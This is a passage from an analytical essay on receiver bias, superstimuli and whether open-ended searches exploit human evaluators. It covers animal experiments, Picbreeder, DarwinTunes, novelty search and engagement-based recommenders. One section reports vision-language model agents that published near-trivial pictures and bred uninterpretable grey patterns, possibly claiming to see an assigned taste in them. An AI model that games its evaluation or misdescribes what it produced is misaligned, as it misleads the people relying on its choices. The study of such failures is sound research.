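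The bias is a side effect of learning to tell the two colours apart, which keeps the pigeon from wasting effort but also makes it prefer a colour it has never seen. The effect is small and bounded, because the best stimulus gains only about 6% over the trained one, and by *x* = 1 the response has fallen well below where it started.

Selection can extend this bound if the receivers keep learning. Suppose each generation of signallers produces the stimulus that drew the strongest response, the next generation of receivers learns to treat it as the rewarded one, and the unrewarded stimulus stays at −1. The signal then moves to 0.29, 0.54, 0.73, 0.89 and 1.02 over the first five generations, soon passing the point where the original receivers would have lost interest. The steps keep shrinking because the further the signal moves from the unrewarded stimulus, the less likely receivers are to confuse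 the two.

### When the response keeps rising

On some dimensions, responding has no peak. In a 1975 experiment, Huff, Sherman and Cohn trained one group of rats to respond to a noise of 78 decibels and not to one of 87, and trained another group the other way round. Responding rose from the unrewarded noise to the rewarded one and kept rising beyond it. The first group responded more to quieter noises and the second to louder ones, so the rats can't simply have preferred loud noises.

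Ghirlanda and Enquist point out that adding bell curves can't produce a response that keeps rising. They start from the sense organs instead, describing each stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor, on a scale from 0 to 1. The *overlap* of two stimuli is what you get by multiplying their activations receptor by receptor and adding up the results. An animal responds more to stimulus *s* as this difference grows:

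*d*(*s*) = overlap with the rewarded stimulus − overlap with the unrewarded stimulus

If a rewarded light activates a single receptor at 0.6 and an unrewarded one activates it at 0.4, then *d*(*s*) = 0.6*s* − 0.4*s* = 0.2*s*. The rewarded light scores 0.12, and a brighter one with an activation of 0.9 scores 0.18. The score keeps rising with brightness until the receptor reaches its maximum activation. If the dimmer light is rewarded instead, the sign flips and the dimmest light scores highest, which matches the results with rats. Colour works differently because changing the wavelength mostly shifts activity from some receptors to others. Past a certain point, the new light no longer activates the receptors that the rewarded one did, and the response falls.

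The formula only ranks stimuli, and Ghirlanda and Enquist acknowledge that it doesn't account for how animals respond to tilted lines. But it fits several older observations. Male grayling butterflies chased darker dummy females more often. Gulls consistently chose the lighter of two grey dummy eggs but did not reliably prefer a pure white one. Ringed plovers, whose eggs have dark brown speckles on light brown, preferred dummies with black speckles on white. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that these dummies exaggerated the contrast between an egg and the sand around it, but they call this interpretation provisional because the plovers saw no other dummies.

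In a search with a human evaluator, whether the user's response to a feature peaks or keeps rising may matter more than the strength of her bias. If her response peaks, selection moves the feature slightly past its useful value and stops. If her response to loudness or contrast keeps rising, selection favors a further increase in every generation.

### Chickens as selectors

In these experiments, people made the stimuli and animals only responded to them. Jansson and Enquist (2005) put chickens in much the same position as Picbreeder's users in *Testing the receiver bias hypothesis empirically with ‘virtual evolution’*. A chicken pecked at signals on a touch-sensitive screen. The experimenters kept the signal it preferred, changed it further in the direction of the preference, and showed the result to the next chicken. They did this for signals that could vary in length, intensity and area.

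All three kinds of signal became considerably exaggerated, beyond what the chickens needed to tell them apart accurately. If exaggeration helped only by making a signal easier to recognise, it should have stopped once recognition was easy. One chicken's peculiar taste is also a poor explanation, because each signal passed from bird to bird.

The experiment shows that a bias can drive exaggeration, but it gives less evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. A signal can always have more length, intensity or area, so an ever-rising response is most likely for these features. The result may not carry over to hue or shape. A signal on a screen also doesn't get heavier or attract predators as it grows, while a real bird with a longer tail might.

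In an earlier study, *A method for simulating signal evolution using real animals* (2000), Forkman and Enquist showed hens several patterns at once and rewarded them for picking certain ones. The rewarded patterns varied along the same dimension that separated them from the others, and they changed over time according to which ones the hens picked. In one experiment, the rewarded patterns gradually became more different from the unrewarded one, as the theory predicts. A second, similar experiment was inconclusive because measurements bunched up at the top or bottom of the scale (ceiling and floor effects), leaving no room for a difference to show.

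*Chickens prefer beautiful humans* (2002) tested responses to human faces without any selection over generations. The experimenters trained some chickens to react to an average female face but not an average male one, and others to do the reverse. The birds' preferences among other faces were then consistent with the sexual preferences of university students. The experimenters suggest that human tastes in faces may come from general properties of nervous systems, without requiring a special mechanism for judging mates.

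Chickens presumably have no evolved interest in human faces, so this is good evidence that discrimination training can produce such a preference by itself. It's weaker evidence about where the students' preferences came from, because two judges can rank faces in the same order for different reasons, and the students had seen faces all their lives, in person and in magazines.

### Simulating signals and receivers together

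Darwin thought that female choice explained the bright colours and elaborate ornaments of many male animals, but he took it for granted that females prefer exaggerated traits. In *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, Enquist and Arak (1993) used simulated neural networks to suggest why they do. They argue that any mechanism for recognising signals inevitably has biases, and that these biases select for particular forms of signal, even if females gain nothing from the exaggeration. A network that reliably recognises males of its own species may respond even more strongly to a male unlike any it has met, and males that vary in that direction will then have more offspring.

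This leaves open whether receivers would evolve to correct the bias. In the Game of Presence they did so repeatedly, but never permanently. In *The evolution of signal form*, Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2002) simulated senders and receivers evolving together. They modeled the receivers' recognition with neural networks and penalized senders for exaggeration. They compared receivers that inherit recognition with receivers that learn it during their lives.

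Kamo and colleagues argue that faster learning by receivers can't drive the evolution of costly, exaggerated signals unless the senders are related or the same sender and receiver meet repeatedly. Otherwise, when a sender's vivid signal helps a receiver learn, rival senders get much of the benefit. Biases in recognition, by contrast, favour the exaggerated sender immediately, and in the simulations they could promote costly exaggeration. Under some conditions, learned recognition led to more exaggerated signals than inherited recognition did.

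However, exaggeration alone doesn't show that a signal exploits the animal responding to it, because an exaggerated signal can also be informative. Ross-Smith describes evidence that the red patch on a gull's bill reflects the bird's health. In yellow-legged gulls, extra carotenoids (pigments that birds can get only from food) made the patch larger, and great black-backed gulls with more intensely coloured patches tended to be in better body condition. A gull that favours a partner with a big red patch may therefore be making a sensible choice, even if the preference began as an accident.

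### Do people have superstimuli?

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett argues in *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010) that people behave much like Tinbergen's birds. On her account, junk food exaggerates the salt, sugar and fat that were once scarce and worth craving, and television exaggerates social cues such as smiling faces and laughter. People now make these stimuli themselves, and companies compete to improve them.

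Evans (2019), in *Sensory Optimization*, makes a related case about visual art. His evidence comes from neural networks trained to label objects in photographs, with almost no exposure to art. *Feature visualisation* starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to make some part of the network respond more. The results are often simplified, intense versions of what that part detects. For early parts of the network, these include zigzags, grids, spots and circles, which are also common in decorative art. Later parts yield things like pointed dog snouts.

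Deep Dream is a variant of this method that amplifies the activity of a whole layer of the network. It tends to fill pictures with dogs if the network had to distinguish 120 breeds among its training photographs. A network that learned to recognise places produces arches and windows instead. So the exaggerations depend on the distinctions the network had to make, as they did with Hanson's pigeons.

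Evans proposes that human artists also adjust an object until it strongly affects the human system for recognising things, though they use trial and intelligence rather than calculated gradients. This would explain how people could invent art, and understand art from distant cultures, without an instinct specific to it. The networks show that such a process could produce art-like images, but not that artists work this way, and Evans grants that the images lack the coherence, emotional expressiveness and variety of human art. He also notes that neuroscience can't yet explain why activating low-level visual features would be pleasant, so the link between strong activation and pleasure remains a hypothesis.

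De Block and Du Laing object to how readily the idea has been extended from birds to people. Much of the writing on human superstimuli relies on Tinbergen and Lorenz's framework, in which a simple sign triggers a fixed, innate behaviour, but researchers who study animal behaviour have largely abandoned it. They also argue that exploiting a bias is substantially different in a species with culture. They suggest that even overeating may be a poor example, because the cause could be how the body controls appetite rather than a special attraction to sweeter or fattier food.

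Culture might make a difference. A songbird can't learn from other songbirds that the polka-dot egg is plaster, but people warn each other, get tired of fashions and pass laws about food labels. They also acquire tastes from one another, which makes it hard to say what the "natural" stimulus for a pop song would be. People may still have receiver biases, and culture can spread an exaggerated stimulus as easily as a warning about it. But a resemblance to the gull's rod isn't enough to show that something is a human superstimulus. Someone making that claim should identify the feature, the response and the purpose from which the response has strayed.

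Bateson, Tovée and colleagues (2014), in *Humans are not fooled by size illusions in attractiveness judgements*, tested one supposed way of exploiting human perception. People in their samples tend to rate thinner women as more attractive, so a woman might look better among larger women if the contrast made her seem thinner. The researchers used photographs of real women with blurred faces. Each display showed two women of medium build, one between two thinner women and the other between two larger ones. After 3.5 seconds the display vanished, and a student said which of the two medium-build women was larger or, in a separate set of trials, which was more attractive.

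The 60 students in the first experiment tended to judge the woman between larger neighbours as thinner, but they did not find her significantly more attractive. A second experiment with 96 students gave the same pattern. Small real differences in build between the two central women clearly affected judgements of attractiveness, so the test could detect some effects.

This suggests that something can distort one judgement without distorting the choices that seem to depend on it. Eye tracking in the second experiment showed that students judging attractiveness spent less time looking at the waist and more at the chest than students judging size, which offers a partial explanation. The study doesn't refute Barrett, because the neighbours created an illusion without changing the woman herself, whereas a superstimulus would change the feature. It also tested only one illusion, on undergraduates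 at a single university.

Even a genuine human superstimulus need not be bad for anyone. Grinde and Husselman (2022) argue in *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* that artists exaggerate the colours and forms that the brain evolved to find rewarding. They argue that enjoying the result does nothing for survival, but they think it makes most people happier over their lifetimes. If they are right, a painting can be a superstimulus and still have high considered value.

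### Images optimised for brain responses

If a picture can be a superstimulus, researchers could try to make one by measuring the brain's response directly and changing the picture to increase it. Several groups tried this in 2019, including Walker and colleagues, who studied the visual cortex of mice, and Ponce and colleagues, who used an image-generating network to evolve images for visual neurons.

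Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimized images using a model in place of a brain. TRIBE v2 predicts how strongly about 20,000 points on the human brain's surface will respond to a video, as measured by a scanner. The researchers chose a region, started from an arbitrary image, and made 3,000 small adjustments, each calculated to raise the predicted response there relative to the rest of the surface. One target was the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects. The resulting images had eye-like patches, nose ridges and jaw outlines.

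| Image | Predicted response of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The model's predicted response to the optimised image is about four times its predicted response to the photograph. Bladon and Bent did not show the images to anyone or measure any brain, so a real face area might respond less to the optimised image than to an ordinary photograph. They also compared the optimised image with only one photograph and one drawing. The ratio depends on where zero lies on the model's scale. Measured from the response to random noise, the predicted response to the optimised image is about 3.6 times as high as that to the photograph.

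The images also show that a superstimulus can be hard to distinguish from an adversarial example. When Bladon and Bent let the search use colour, the predicted response rose only from 0.339 to 0.343, but the picture acquired a fine pink and teal texture that they regard as adversarial. The face was still recognisable underneath. Across repeated runs, the highest-scoring image was not clearly the most face-like, and a person choosing by eye would probably have picked another. So the search had begun to select for something that raises the model's response but doesn't matter to people looking for a face.

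## Art bred by human choice, and whether having no fixed goal prevents exploitation

People have bred pictures on computers since the 1980s, usually without a target, so there is a long record of what human evaluators choose freely. Richard Dawkins wrote an early program of this kind for his book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). It drew small branching figures, which he called biomorphs, and he picked one from each screenful to be the parent of the next. He expected them to look like trees, but when some looked like insects, he started breeding from whichever looked most like an insect.

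Secretan and colleagues describe several systems that offered the same kind of choice to the public. Karl Sims built two museum exhibits in the 1990s. In Genetic Images, visitors selected pictures by standing in front of displays, and in Galápagos they selected virtual three-dimensional creatures. Electric Sheep is a screen saver that shows fractal animations and lets viewers vote for the ones they like. The website Pfeiffer bred only snowflakes, but it still collected over 68,000 inputs from users.

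A vote in Electric Sheep means that someone liked an animation while it was on the screen. Nobody seems to have asked voters a month later whether they still liked it, so we can't tell how much of the animations' appeal came from exploiting viewers' attention and taste.

### What Picbreeder's users bred

Picbreeder gives a better idea of what people were looking for, because they could tag the pictures they published. The ten most common tags were Face, Eye, Alien, Creature, Fish, Bird, Cool Pattern, Dog, Animal and Ghost. Secretan and colleagues found these tags on 1,085 pictures, or 14.2% of the total. All but Cool Pattern suggest something with eyes or a face. Random selection produced nothing recognisable, so this tendency must have come from users choosing pictures that looked alive. The count may be slightly inflated, because the site suggested existing tags as people typed.

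Symmetry is harder to attribute to the users, because the functions in Picbreeder's networks tend to produce it before anyone makes a choice. Sims and others went further and gave their programs ready-made blurs and gradients. Secretan and colleagues think such functions make attractive pictures quicker to find, and concede that the results may look better than Picbreeder's. A feature that recurs in evolved art may therefore reflect the programmer's taste as much as the public's. We also can't tell whether users favoured saturated colours, because the tags record what a picture shows and not how vivid it is.

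Exploitation requires immediate appeal to rise, and it isn't clear that it rose on Picbreeder. If long lineages had been accumulating a shared bias, their pictures should have drawn higher ratings than the pictures they came from. But ratings barely increased with the number of generations behind a picture, and the number of people who later branched from it didn't increase (the correlation was −0.02).

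This is only weak evidence that no exploitation occurred. Users presumably judged each picture against the others on the site, so a general rise in appeal could have raised their standards too and left the average rating unchanged. Popularity also reinforced itself. The site put highly rated pictures on its front page, and on average 1.09 users branched from a top-rated picture, compared with 0.27 for pictures overall. Huizinga and colleagues warn that a picture that spends a long time on the front page may have many more descendants than an equally good one that never appeared there. As with Electric Sheep, the site didn't collect anyone's considered judgement, so we can't tell from the record whether exploitation occurred.

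### A tune bred by thousands of listeners

The DarwinTunes experiment did the same with music. MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) report in *Evolution of music by public choice* that 6,931 people rated short audio loops over 2,513 generations. The scale had five points and, according to New Music USA's *DarwinTunes and Cultural Reductionism*, ran from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". The experiment recombined and mutated the best-liked loops and discarded the rest. All the ratings shaped a single population, as in Living Image.

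Appeal rose considerably in the early generations but soon levelled off. The BEACON Center, whose researchers study evolution in computers, summarises a commentary by its member Chris Adami on why this happened. Rhythmic complexity and clear chords both made a loop more appealing and tended to occur together, but mating probably kept separating them. If that is right, the listeners may have been willing to reward better loops, but the generator failed to pass on what they had already chosen. The plateau would then be weak evidence about whether people learn to resist being exploited, though it does show that the inheritance premise can fail in a real search.

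It's also unclear why ratings rose early on. The loops moved towards chords and rhythms familiar from Western pop, so they may have become better music or just more like what the listeners already knew. Asking people which loops they still enjoyed on the hundredth hearing might have helped distinguish these explanations, but the published results concern ratings given during the experiment.

Music can come to sound familiar without an audience selecting it. Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, compare DarwinTunes with experiments in which people learn an artificial language from one another in a chain. No one chooses which versions survive, but each person remembers some things better than others and changes the language a little, until the language has basic properties of real ones. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*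 describes a similar result with drum patterns, which quickly developed features found in music around the world as people copied them.

DarwinTunes made its changes at random, so the listeners were responsible for the direction it took. But human songwriters have much the same taste as their audience, and may add a catchy chord before listeners have had a chance to select it. A bias shared by creators and evaluators can therefore spread faster than a model with random mutation would predict. So the spread of a feature through real music isn't by itself evidence that listeners selected it.

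### What tiredness does to judgement

People probably look less carefully at the eleventh screen of pictures than at the first. The median Picbreeder session lasted 11 generations, and about 71% of sessions ended within 20, though one lasted 765 (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*). Branching produced long lineages without making people look at each picture for longer.

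*Interactive music composition driven by feature evolution* describes how fatigue might spoil a search for melodies. Tired listeners lose focus and give inconsistent or even contradictory ratings. The search then fails to settle, so the program seems to ignore the listeners' ratings, which tires them further. This is plausible, but the paper assumes it and tests its program on simulated listeners.

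Whether fatigue encourages exploitation depends on how it changes the evaluator's scores. In the earlier hypothetical example, an evaluator chooses among 15 artifacts, and her scores have variances of 1 for value, 1 for bias and 2 for noise. Fatigue might only make her scores more erratic, or it might make her stop noticing qualities that take effort to see.

| Evaluator | Gain in value from one choice | Gain in bias |
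|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Tired and erratic (noise doubles to 4) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Tired and superficial (value counts for half as much in her score) | 0.48 | 0.96 |

A tired evaluator who chooses erratically slows the whole search but doesn't bias it. With a tired evaluator who judges superficially, the search gains half as much value as bias, whereas with a fresh evaluator it gains equal amounts of each. The superficial case seems plausible, but these studies don't establish which case is more common.

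*Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to having people judge their choices a second time. Sixteen volunteers had to breed images of a particular shoe and a particular face for at least ten generations, using a network trained to produce realistic pictures. The researchers then shuffled all the pictures each volunteer had selected and asked the volunteer to pick the best shoe and the best face.

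On average, the best face came 79% of the way through the search and the best shoe 56%. Picking at random from ten generations would average 55%, so the choice of shoe looks like a guess. That fits the researchers' observation that volunteers found a good shoe early and then bred near-identical copies of it. The faces do seem to have improved, even when judged with their order no longer visible.

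The volunteers were judging resemblance to a target, only a few minutes later, so this check isn't quite a measure of what people value on reflection. But it takes almost no effort, and a site like Picbreeder could have done it by showing users their own selections again the following week. Any such check is harder to trust if the search has changed the standard people use to judge its results, which can happen. Bontrager and colleagues mention that if a crime victim used the system to reconstruct an attacker's face, the faces on the screen might alter her memory of him.

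### The case that having no goal protects people

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed novelty search because a fixed objective can mislead a search, as resemblance to a skull did. Woolley and Stanley say that any measure of similarity to a chosen target may be a "false compass". Their argument is about whether a search finds anything good, but it extends naturally to whether a search exploits its evaluators. If a search has no target, perhaps Goodhart's law doesn't apply, because there is no score to *over-optimise*, that is, to raise until the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse.

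People also seem poorly suited to being a fixed target, because they get bored, disagree with one another, and change their minds partway through, as Dawkins did when he saw an insect. Woolley and Stanley consider it an advantage of human selection that a person's criteria will probably change during the search. An exaggeration that appeals to one user may therefore not appeal to the next, and the search will then drop it.

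There is a good deal of truth in the idea that having no fixed goal prevents exploitation, but a bias can survive a change of goal. Goals certainly changed on Picbreeder, where Earle and colleagues trace a picture of a car back through pictures of a frog, an eye and a face. But someone who gives up on breeding a frog and turns to a car may still prefer whichever picture has two bright round shapes side by side, which would be eyes on the frog and headlights on the car. The change of goal would protect her only if it also changed what catches her eye.

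A search with no target can still favor the same qualities throughout if it keeps selecting by the same score. Nobody running DarwinTunes had a particular tune in mind, but the program used one rating scale from start to finish and bred from the loops that scored highest on it.

### Boredom and the search for novelty

A search that keeps producing the same picture reliably bores its users, but one that keeps reusing whatever made the picture appealing may not. A user who is tired of one face can breed another, and the frequency of faces, creatures and ghosts on Picbreeder suggests that many people did something like this.

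Boredom can even push art consistently toward exaggeration. *Statistical Evolutionary Laws in Music Styles* found that rare musical events became steadily more frequent over the history of Western classical music. The study explains this with a model in which creators and evaluators adapt to each other, and the evaluators reward both novelty and typicality. When novelty counts, the average frequency of rare events in the model grows almost exponentially. Listeners get used to one generation's surprises, so the next generation of composers has to supply more of them. This trend isn't necessarily exploitation, because the later music may well be better, and the study didn't measure that.

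Novelty search has a similar tendency, and it's easy to see in the formula. The novelty of a candidate *x* is its average distance from the *k* most similar candidates found so far:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μ_*k*)]

Suppose the search has already produced pictures with contrasts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that *k* is 2. A new picture with a contrast of 2.5 is 0.5 from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.5. A picture with a contrast of 6 is 2 and 3 away from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 2.5. Exaggeration is therefore an easy way to be novel when the search has not yet produced extreme pictures.

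Unlike a fixed score, a novelty score stops rewarding an exaggeration once enough pictures have it. Novelty search by itself therefore reaches extremes but doesn't stay at them. Exploitation begins when an evaluator chooses from the pictures the search finds.

A search for novelty gives her a much wider range of appearances to choose from, and actors in the Game of Presence extracted more effort when they had more choices. If the bias each appearance triggers follows a bell curve, the most alluring of 15 unrelated appearances is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 3.2 for the most alluring of 1,000 and 3.9 for the most alluring of 10,000. The maximum grows slowly, but it would grow faster if a few appearances triggered exceptionally strong bias.

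Each of those pictures might turn up only once. It matters only if people notice it and breed from it, and both are likely on a site that displays its most popular pictures. So I expect novelty to help an ordinary user find better pictures, and also to help the search find pictures that exploit her.

### Why shared biases outlast personal ones

Disagreement among users protects them only from biases they don't share. Suppose each selection moves some feature of a picture by 0.1 in a direction everyone favours, and by another 0.5 up or down at random, depending on who is choosing. The personal push is five times as strong, so you can learn almost nothing about the shared push from a single choice.

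After *n* selections, the shared pushes add up to 0.1*n*. The personal pushes mostly cancel. Each one adds 0.25 to the expected square of their sum, so the sum is typically about 0.5√*n* in size.

| Selections, each by a different person | Total shared push | Typical total of personal pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 400 | 40 | 10 |

The shared bias catches up after 25 selections and is four times as large after 400. Disagreement among users delays this but doesn't stop it. If people share an ability to recognise a well-made picture, the effect of that ability accumulates in the same way.

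The table assumes a new person at every step, but Picbreeder's average picture came from roughly 11 sessions of about 14 generations each, or about 151 generations in total. If one user pushes the same way throughout her session, she moves the feature by 7, and 11 such users typically move it by a total of about 23, since their pushes partly cancel. The shared push over 151 generations comes to only 15. The comparison depends on the number of people, and with these figures the shared bias takes 25 of them, or some 350 generations, to catch up. A typical Picbreeder picture would still reflect its particular breeders' tastes more than the shared bias. That bias would be easier to find by averaging over many unrelated lineages, where the personal tastes would again cancel out.

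Personal tastes may also cancel out less than the sum suggests, because some people choose far more often than others. Stanley says in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that the site had over 1,000 users by its seventh year. But when Secretan and colleagues examined it, one user had published about a third of all the pictures, and the ten most prolific users had published over half of the top-rated ones. People also choose whose work to continue. Someone who likes insects will tend to branch from a picture of an insect, so successive users in a lineage may have similar tastes. *The cultural evolution of distortion in music* models the spread of a feature that some people like and others don't, and finds that the outcome depends on who associates with whom and who copies whom.

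Over the 2,513 selections in DarwinTunes, a constant shared push of 0.1 would add up to 251, compared with about 25 for personal pushes. Yet the loops' appeal levelled off early. A shared bias lasts as long as people have it, but the generator limits how far it can move the artifacts.

### Vision-language models in place of the users

Earle and colleagues reran Picbreeder with vision-language models making the choices, keeping the original networks and screens. At the start of each session, an agent saw 100 images from the archive, including the top-rated, the most branched and a random sample, and either branched from one or started from scratch. It chose parents for 20 generations and then had to publish a picture. The researchers fixed the length because agents that could stop at any time published almost immediately, often with only trivial changes. Other instances of the model supplied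 the ratings. Most experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each setting for 2,000 sessions and repeated it with six random seeds.

They scored the archives in three main ways. *Semantic recall* measures how well the archive's best-matching picture fits each of 1,824 everyday nouns, as judged by another model. *Visual coverage* measures how widely the pictures vary in appearance. *Semantic coverage* measures how widely they vary in meaning, using one-sentence captions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

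| Setting | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: no personas, one earlier step in view | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| A quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| All selections random, model still branches and rates | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Ten earlier steps in view | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Whole session in view, plus a request for novelty | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 |
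| 10 personas | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 |
| 100 personas | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 |
| 1,000 personas | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Everything random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Human archive | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

When the agents chose without any randomness, they filled the archive with dozens of slight variations on a few forms, such as foxes and fishbones. Some random selection made the archive more varied but the pictures less sharp, and recall fell when half or more of the selections were random. The agents also kept returning to the same few parents. Noise barely changed this, and the researchers report that the model always had a clear favourite, even among very noisy images.

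Agents that could see only the current screen published duplicates, and showing them one earlier step largely fixed this. Showing them ten made things worse, and several runs produced great numbers of nearly photographic soda cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues suggest that with a longer history, an agent may keep reinforcing a goal it has already set itself. Scores recovered when agents could see the whole session, but these agents were also told not to publish anything redundant or boring, so the improvement may not be due to memory. Boredom is supposed to protect a search with human users, but it evidently can't be relied on when models do the choosing.

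To imitate a crowd, the researchers had a model write 1,000 one-line personality traits, such as a preference for images that evoke the smell of campfire smoke, and gave each session one trait at random from a pool. When the pool held ten traits, the personas tended to work in separate parts of the archive. One looking for the dry red of terracotta clay published many almost identical red squares. Personal tastes didn't cancel out in this case because nothing forced the personas to work on the same pictures.

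With 1,000 personas, semantic coverage reached 0.734, the highest of any model setting and about the same as the human archive. The lead over the best setting without personas (0.717) is only slightly larger than its statistical uncertainty, so it may be due to chance. But 10 to 20% of the pictures were uninterpretable, finely detailed patterns, mostly grey, that were almost absent from the other settings. An archive with so much apparent nonsense still scored surprisingly well for variety of meaning.

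The score depends on captions, and a model asked to describe a meaningless pattern will write something, so the patterns will look diverse if the captions differ. Earle and colleagues propose captioning the same image repeatedly to see whether the descriptions agree, but hadn't done so. Because Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the pictures and wrote the captions, the same weakness could have affected the selection as well as the score.

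A bias shared by all the personas can't fully explain the patterns, because the same model plays every persona and produced hardly any of these patterns without them. Earle and colleagues suspect that a model playing a role may claim to see its assigned taste in a picture that doesn't match it. If many personas can read a pattern this way, new ones would keep choosing to breed it. Some traits also described a taste for noise more or less directly, including one about liking bad analogue television reception, so an agent with that trait that breeds static is following its assigned taste.

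### Fooling images

Earle and colleagues compare the patterns to adversarial attacks and cite *Deep neural networks are easily fooled* (2015), in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune bred pictures using an image classifier's confidence as the score. The process produced pictures that people couldn't recognise but that the classifier labelled with high confidence as familiar objects. The same researchers then worked on *innovation engines*, which search for new kinds of picture and use a trained classifier to decide what counts as new. Earle and colleagues describe this work as the closest precedent for their own system.

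The 2015 search maximized a fixed score, so its result is unsurprising given Goodhart's law. It also doesn't show whether today's models would accept the same pictures. The 2026 experiment is more informative about open-ended search, because the agents could choose which lineages to pursue and no central score selected among them. The agents did have a goal of sorts, since they were instructed to evolve images that resemble familiar objects, an instruction Picbreeder's users never received. The grey patterns fail by that standard, but the agents chose to publish them anyway.

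So varied evaluators and freedom to change direction aren't enough to keep meaningless pictures out when the evaluators are models. The experiment can't show that people would accept them, because it used one model given a thousand traits. A thousand people would each judge the pictures for themselves and could leave if the static bored them. The researchers didn't ask people to rate the archives, though they recommend doing so. Their impression was that the human pictures were sharper and more evocative, but the human archive and the one with the grey patterns differ by 0.004 on semantic coverage.

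## Attention, engagement and what people want on reflection

A Picbreeder user who clicks on a picture is knowingly asking for more pictures like it. Someone who taps a headline usually just wants to read the article, but the app may treat the tap as a request for similar articles. News apps and social media platforms decide what to show people largely from *engagement*, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares. This gives them far more selections than any picture-breeding site ever had, but it is much less clear what each selection meant.

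### What a click can record

Suppose a woman scrolling through a feed taps on "He opened his late father's toolbox and immediately called the police". Her tap might mean that she noticed the post, was curious about it, or liked what she could see of it. It might also mean that she endorses it, in the sense that on reflection she would want the feed to show her more posts like it.

A face, a bright colour or a sudden movement is enough to attract attention, and people can notice a flashing advert without caring what it is for.

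In 1994 the economist George Loewenstein proposed that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know, and that the gap bothers them until they close it. Clickbait headlines fit this account well. If a headline mentions that a man found something in his father's toolbox but leaves out what it was, a reader can see that something is missing. "Man finds old grenade in father's toolbox" contains more information and gives her less reason to tap. She can also be curious about an article she won't like, because she has to tap to find out whether it is any good. If an editor tries two headlines on the same article and keeps the one that gets more clicks, the extra clicks can't be due to a better article.

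People can like something without endorsing it. A reader might enjoy a cruel thread about a stranger's wedding and later wish that her feed would stop showing her such things. She may also sincerely want reports on her town's school budget but never tap on one.

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined six months of logs from a news app, including 17,512 clicks. A click in these logs shows that a user opened an article, but not how long she stayed, whether she read it, or whether the app's recommendations led her to it. Among clicks made on days when the app had logged a list of recommendations for that user, 11.29% were on an article in the list, compared with 9.13% for a chance baseline matched by date. Many clicks came through other routes, such as notifications, search and sections of headlines. A recommender trained on all the clicks would learn partly from choices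 its recommendations had little to do with.

### Creators and ranking as one search

A *recommender* is a program that selects and orders the posts each person sees. The recommender and the people who create the posts together form a single search. Creators vary the posts by trying different subjects, captions and thumbnails. The recommender selects among them by showing more people the posts it predicts will get engagement. Creators see which posts did well and copy their formats, so the next round starts from those.

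In April 2023, Twitter's ranking program predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including replying, retweeting, and lingering on the tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Lingering counted as engagement even when the reader was appalled by the tweet.

The two halves of this search, recommenders and creators, probably cater to different tastes. A recommender can adjust quickly to one person's habits, so it can serve a taste that hardly anyone else has. Creators mostly see totals and copy whatever worked on many people. Like long Picbreeder lineages, their half of the search should therefore favor biases that people share. Creators also adapt more slowly, and a study that compares two ways of ranking today's posts will miss any effect that earlier rankings had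 on which posts people made.

### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a guest at a party who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host, who wants to please her, might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping he will take it away. Like this host, the platform in their model wants its users to be happy but can only see how much they consume.

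Each user in the model has two selves. Suppose a user is watching a series of short videos. Her reflective self values each video at v̄ on average while she is still interested. After each video she stays interested with probability *q*, and once she loses interest, further videos are worth nothing to her. With every video she also gives up *W*, the value of what she would otherwise be doing.

The viewer's impulsive self reacts faster than her reflective self, which decides only when the impulsive self does nothing. After each video, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one with probability *p*, whether or not the reflective self would like to stop. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this property of the videos *moreishness*.

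She watches 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average before losing interest, and then a further *p*/(1 − *p*) because she can't stop. So:

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected welfare = (v̄ − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Her reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if she expects her welfare to be positive. To see how the two quantities can move in opposite directions, let v̄ = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and make the videos steadily more moreish without making them any better:

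| Moreishness *p* | Videos watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform sees only the middle column, where her sessions get longer until she suddenly quits. At *p* = 0.75 she watches three more videos than at the start, and her welfare is three points lower. If the platform had instead made videos that held her interest for longer, raising *q* to 0.875 and leaving *p* at zero, she would also have watched eight videos, but her welfare would have been 8. The platform can't distinguish these two cases from session length alone.

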